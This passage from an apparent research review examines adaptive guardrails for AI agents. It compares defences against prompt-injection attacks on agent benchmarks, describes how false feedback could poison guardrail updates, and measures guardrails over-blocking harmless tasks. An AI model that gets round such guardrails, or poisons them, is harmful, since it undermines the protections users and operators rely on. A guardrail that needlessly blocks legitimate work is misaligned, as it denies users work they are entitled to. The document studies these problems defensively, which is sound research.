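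The LatentBoundaryBench results are also consistent with Prediction 4, because information about the user helped where the request and its immediate context were not enough. The benchmark's attacks fit the user's stated task and use the same tools as legitimate requests, and the user's rules appear nowhere in the text. With GPT-4o-mini running the agent, one rival defence let it complete 97.5% of tasks but also let every attack through. Another let through only 3.8% of attacks, but the agent completed only 3.5% of tasks. Neither defence could tell attacks from legitimate requests, while AgentAntibody could once feedback had revealed the user's rule.

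Weng and colleagues also tried a "vaccine", a memory that already contained nine antibodies. Three experienced users of AI agents wrote them from general security knowledge, without seeing the attacks. On AgentDyn, the vaccine cut the average attack success rate across four models from 8.8% to 3.7%. It also cut the agents' success rate on harmless tasks, with no attack present, from 63% to 52%. Tasks on AgentDyn often require the agent to follow useful instructions from other people, and these instructions can easily match general attack patterns. This result matches Prediction 5, that a system will block more harmless content when it remembers attacks without enough harmless examples to correct it. On AgentDojo, the vaccine made almost no difference to success on harmless tasks.

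The feedback in these tests came from the benchmarks' scoring program, which checked whether each attack had succeeded. The program gave at most ten reports of each kind per agent, which is a reasonable number to expect from busy people, but its reports were always correct. Real users may not notice that an agent has sent a document to the wrong person.

### Poisoned updates

An attacker can also try to influence what a guardrail learns, for example by supplying false feedback. Axelsson raised this risk for anomaly detectors, and pH had it too. The attacker might want the guardrail to accept something harmful, or to block harmless requests and so disrupt the service.

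AdaptiveGuard seems exposed to this kind of disruption. If live updates treated anomalies as attacks, someone could send it many strange but harmless requests and train it to block such requests from other people. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. In SESG, staff have to confirm a threat before training begins. Ming and colleagues chose not to automate this step because human confirmation makes the system hard to poison.

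AgentAntibody automatically removes names, addresses and other specific details from a proposed antibody, and changes only the antibody that caused the response. It then replays the event to make sure the update has the intended effect. These steps prevent badly constructed updates, but they don't verify the user's report. If someone marks a legitimate action as an attack, an antibody that blocks it will pass the replay. Each agent has its own memory, which limits how far the error can spread.

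*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a more cautious process. A new attack or a classification error can start an investigation, but it never automatically changes the deployed guardrail. The system records where each example came from and limits how many can come from any one source. It also keeps all variants from one attack campaign in the same data split, so that the test set doesn't contain near copies of training examples. For live requests without labels, a stronger model makes a second classification without access to the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then examine the disagreements and a sample of the agreements, which could reveal mistakes that both made.

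Updates can do damage even without an attacker, and *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points to several cases in which a security company's faulty update broke its customers' systems. The paper also describes how Cisco updates its guardrails. Cisco first responds to a new attack with a hand-written signature, because a signature's effect on other traffic is easy to predict. A retrained model catches more variants but takes days or weeks to release. Cisco runs the new version in the background alongside the old one, compares their decisions, and then gradually moves customers over.

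Swanda and colleagues also explain why test labels have to be more accurate than the guardrail needs to be. If 0.5% of the test prompts labeled "harmless" are really harmful, a perfect guardrail would flag them all and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, so the testers couldn't tell whether it met a target of 0.1%. The paper gives no measured error rates for Cisco's own system.

### Changes in harmless use

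None of these groups tracked false alarms for long enough to test Prediction 3, that false alarms rise when harmless use changes faster than the guardrail relearns it. SESG's six rounds took place within about three months, and AgentAntibody's tests ended after 80 attacks. SESG's staff may notice a harmless change in use, but only a missed threat starts a new round of training, so nothing in the loop would automatically correct a guardrail that gradually blocked more harmless requests.

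The tests also contained too few harmless requests. Attacks on AgentAntibody outnumbered harmless tasks by at least four to one, but attacks on most real services are rare. On the public benchmarks, each agent had 15 harmless tasks. Even if a system blocked none of them, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Yu and colleagues used equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests in their main tests, and found that performance remained good when they varied the proportions.

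*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) is better suited to the question because its 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests are dated, from February to December 2023. This makes it possible to train a detector on one month and test it on later ones. Most other test sets have no dates. However, about 17% of the requests in *JailbreaksOverTime* are jailbreaks, and the harmless ones come from before AI agents were widely used. The researchers who built it would have preferred real traffic from AI companies but couldn't get it for privacy reasons.

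An operator could test Prediction 3 on its own traffic. In the earlier hypothetical case, a year without retraining added 1.2 percentage points to the false positive rate. If the rate started at 0.5%, comparing a random sample of about 1,200 harmless requests from the start of the year with another of the same size from the end would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If attacks are rare, reviewers would need to judge only a few dozen blocked requests.
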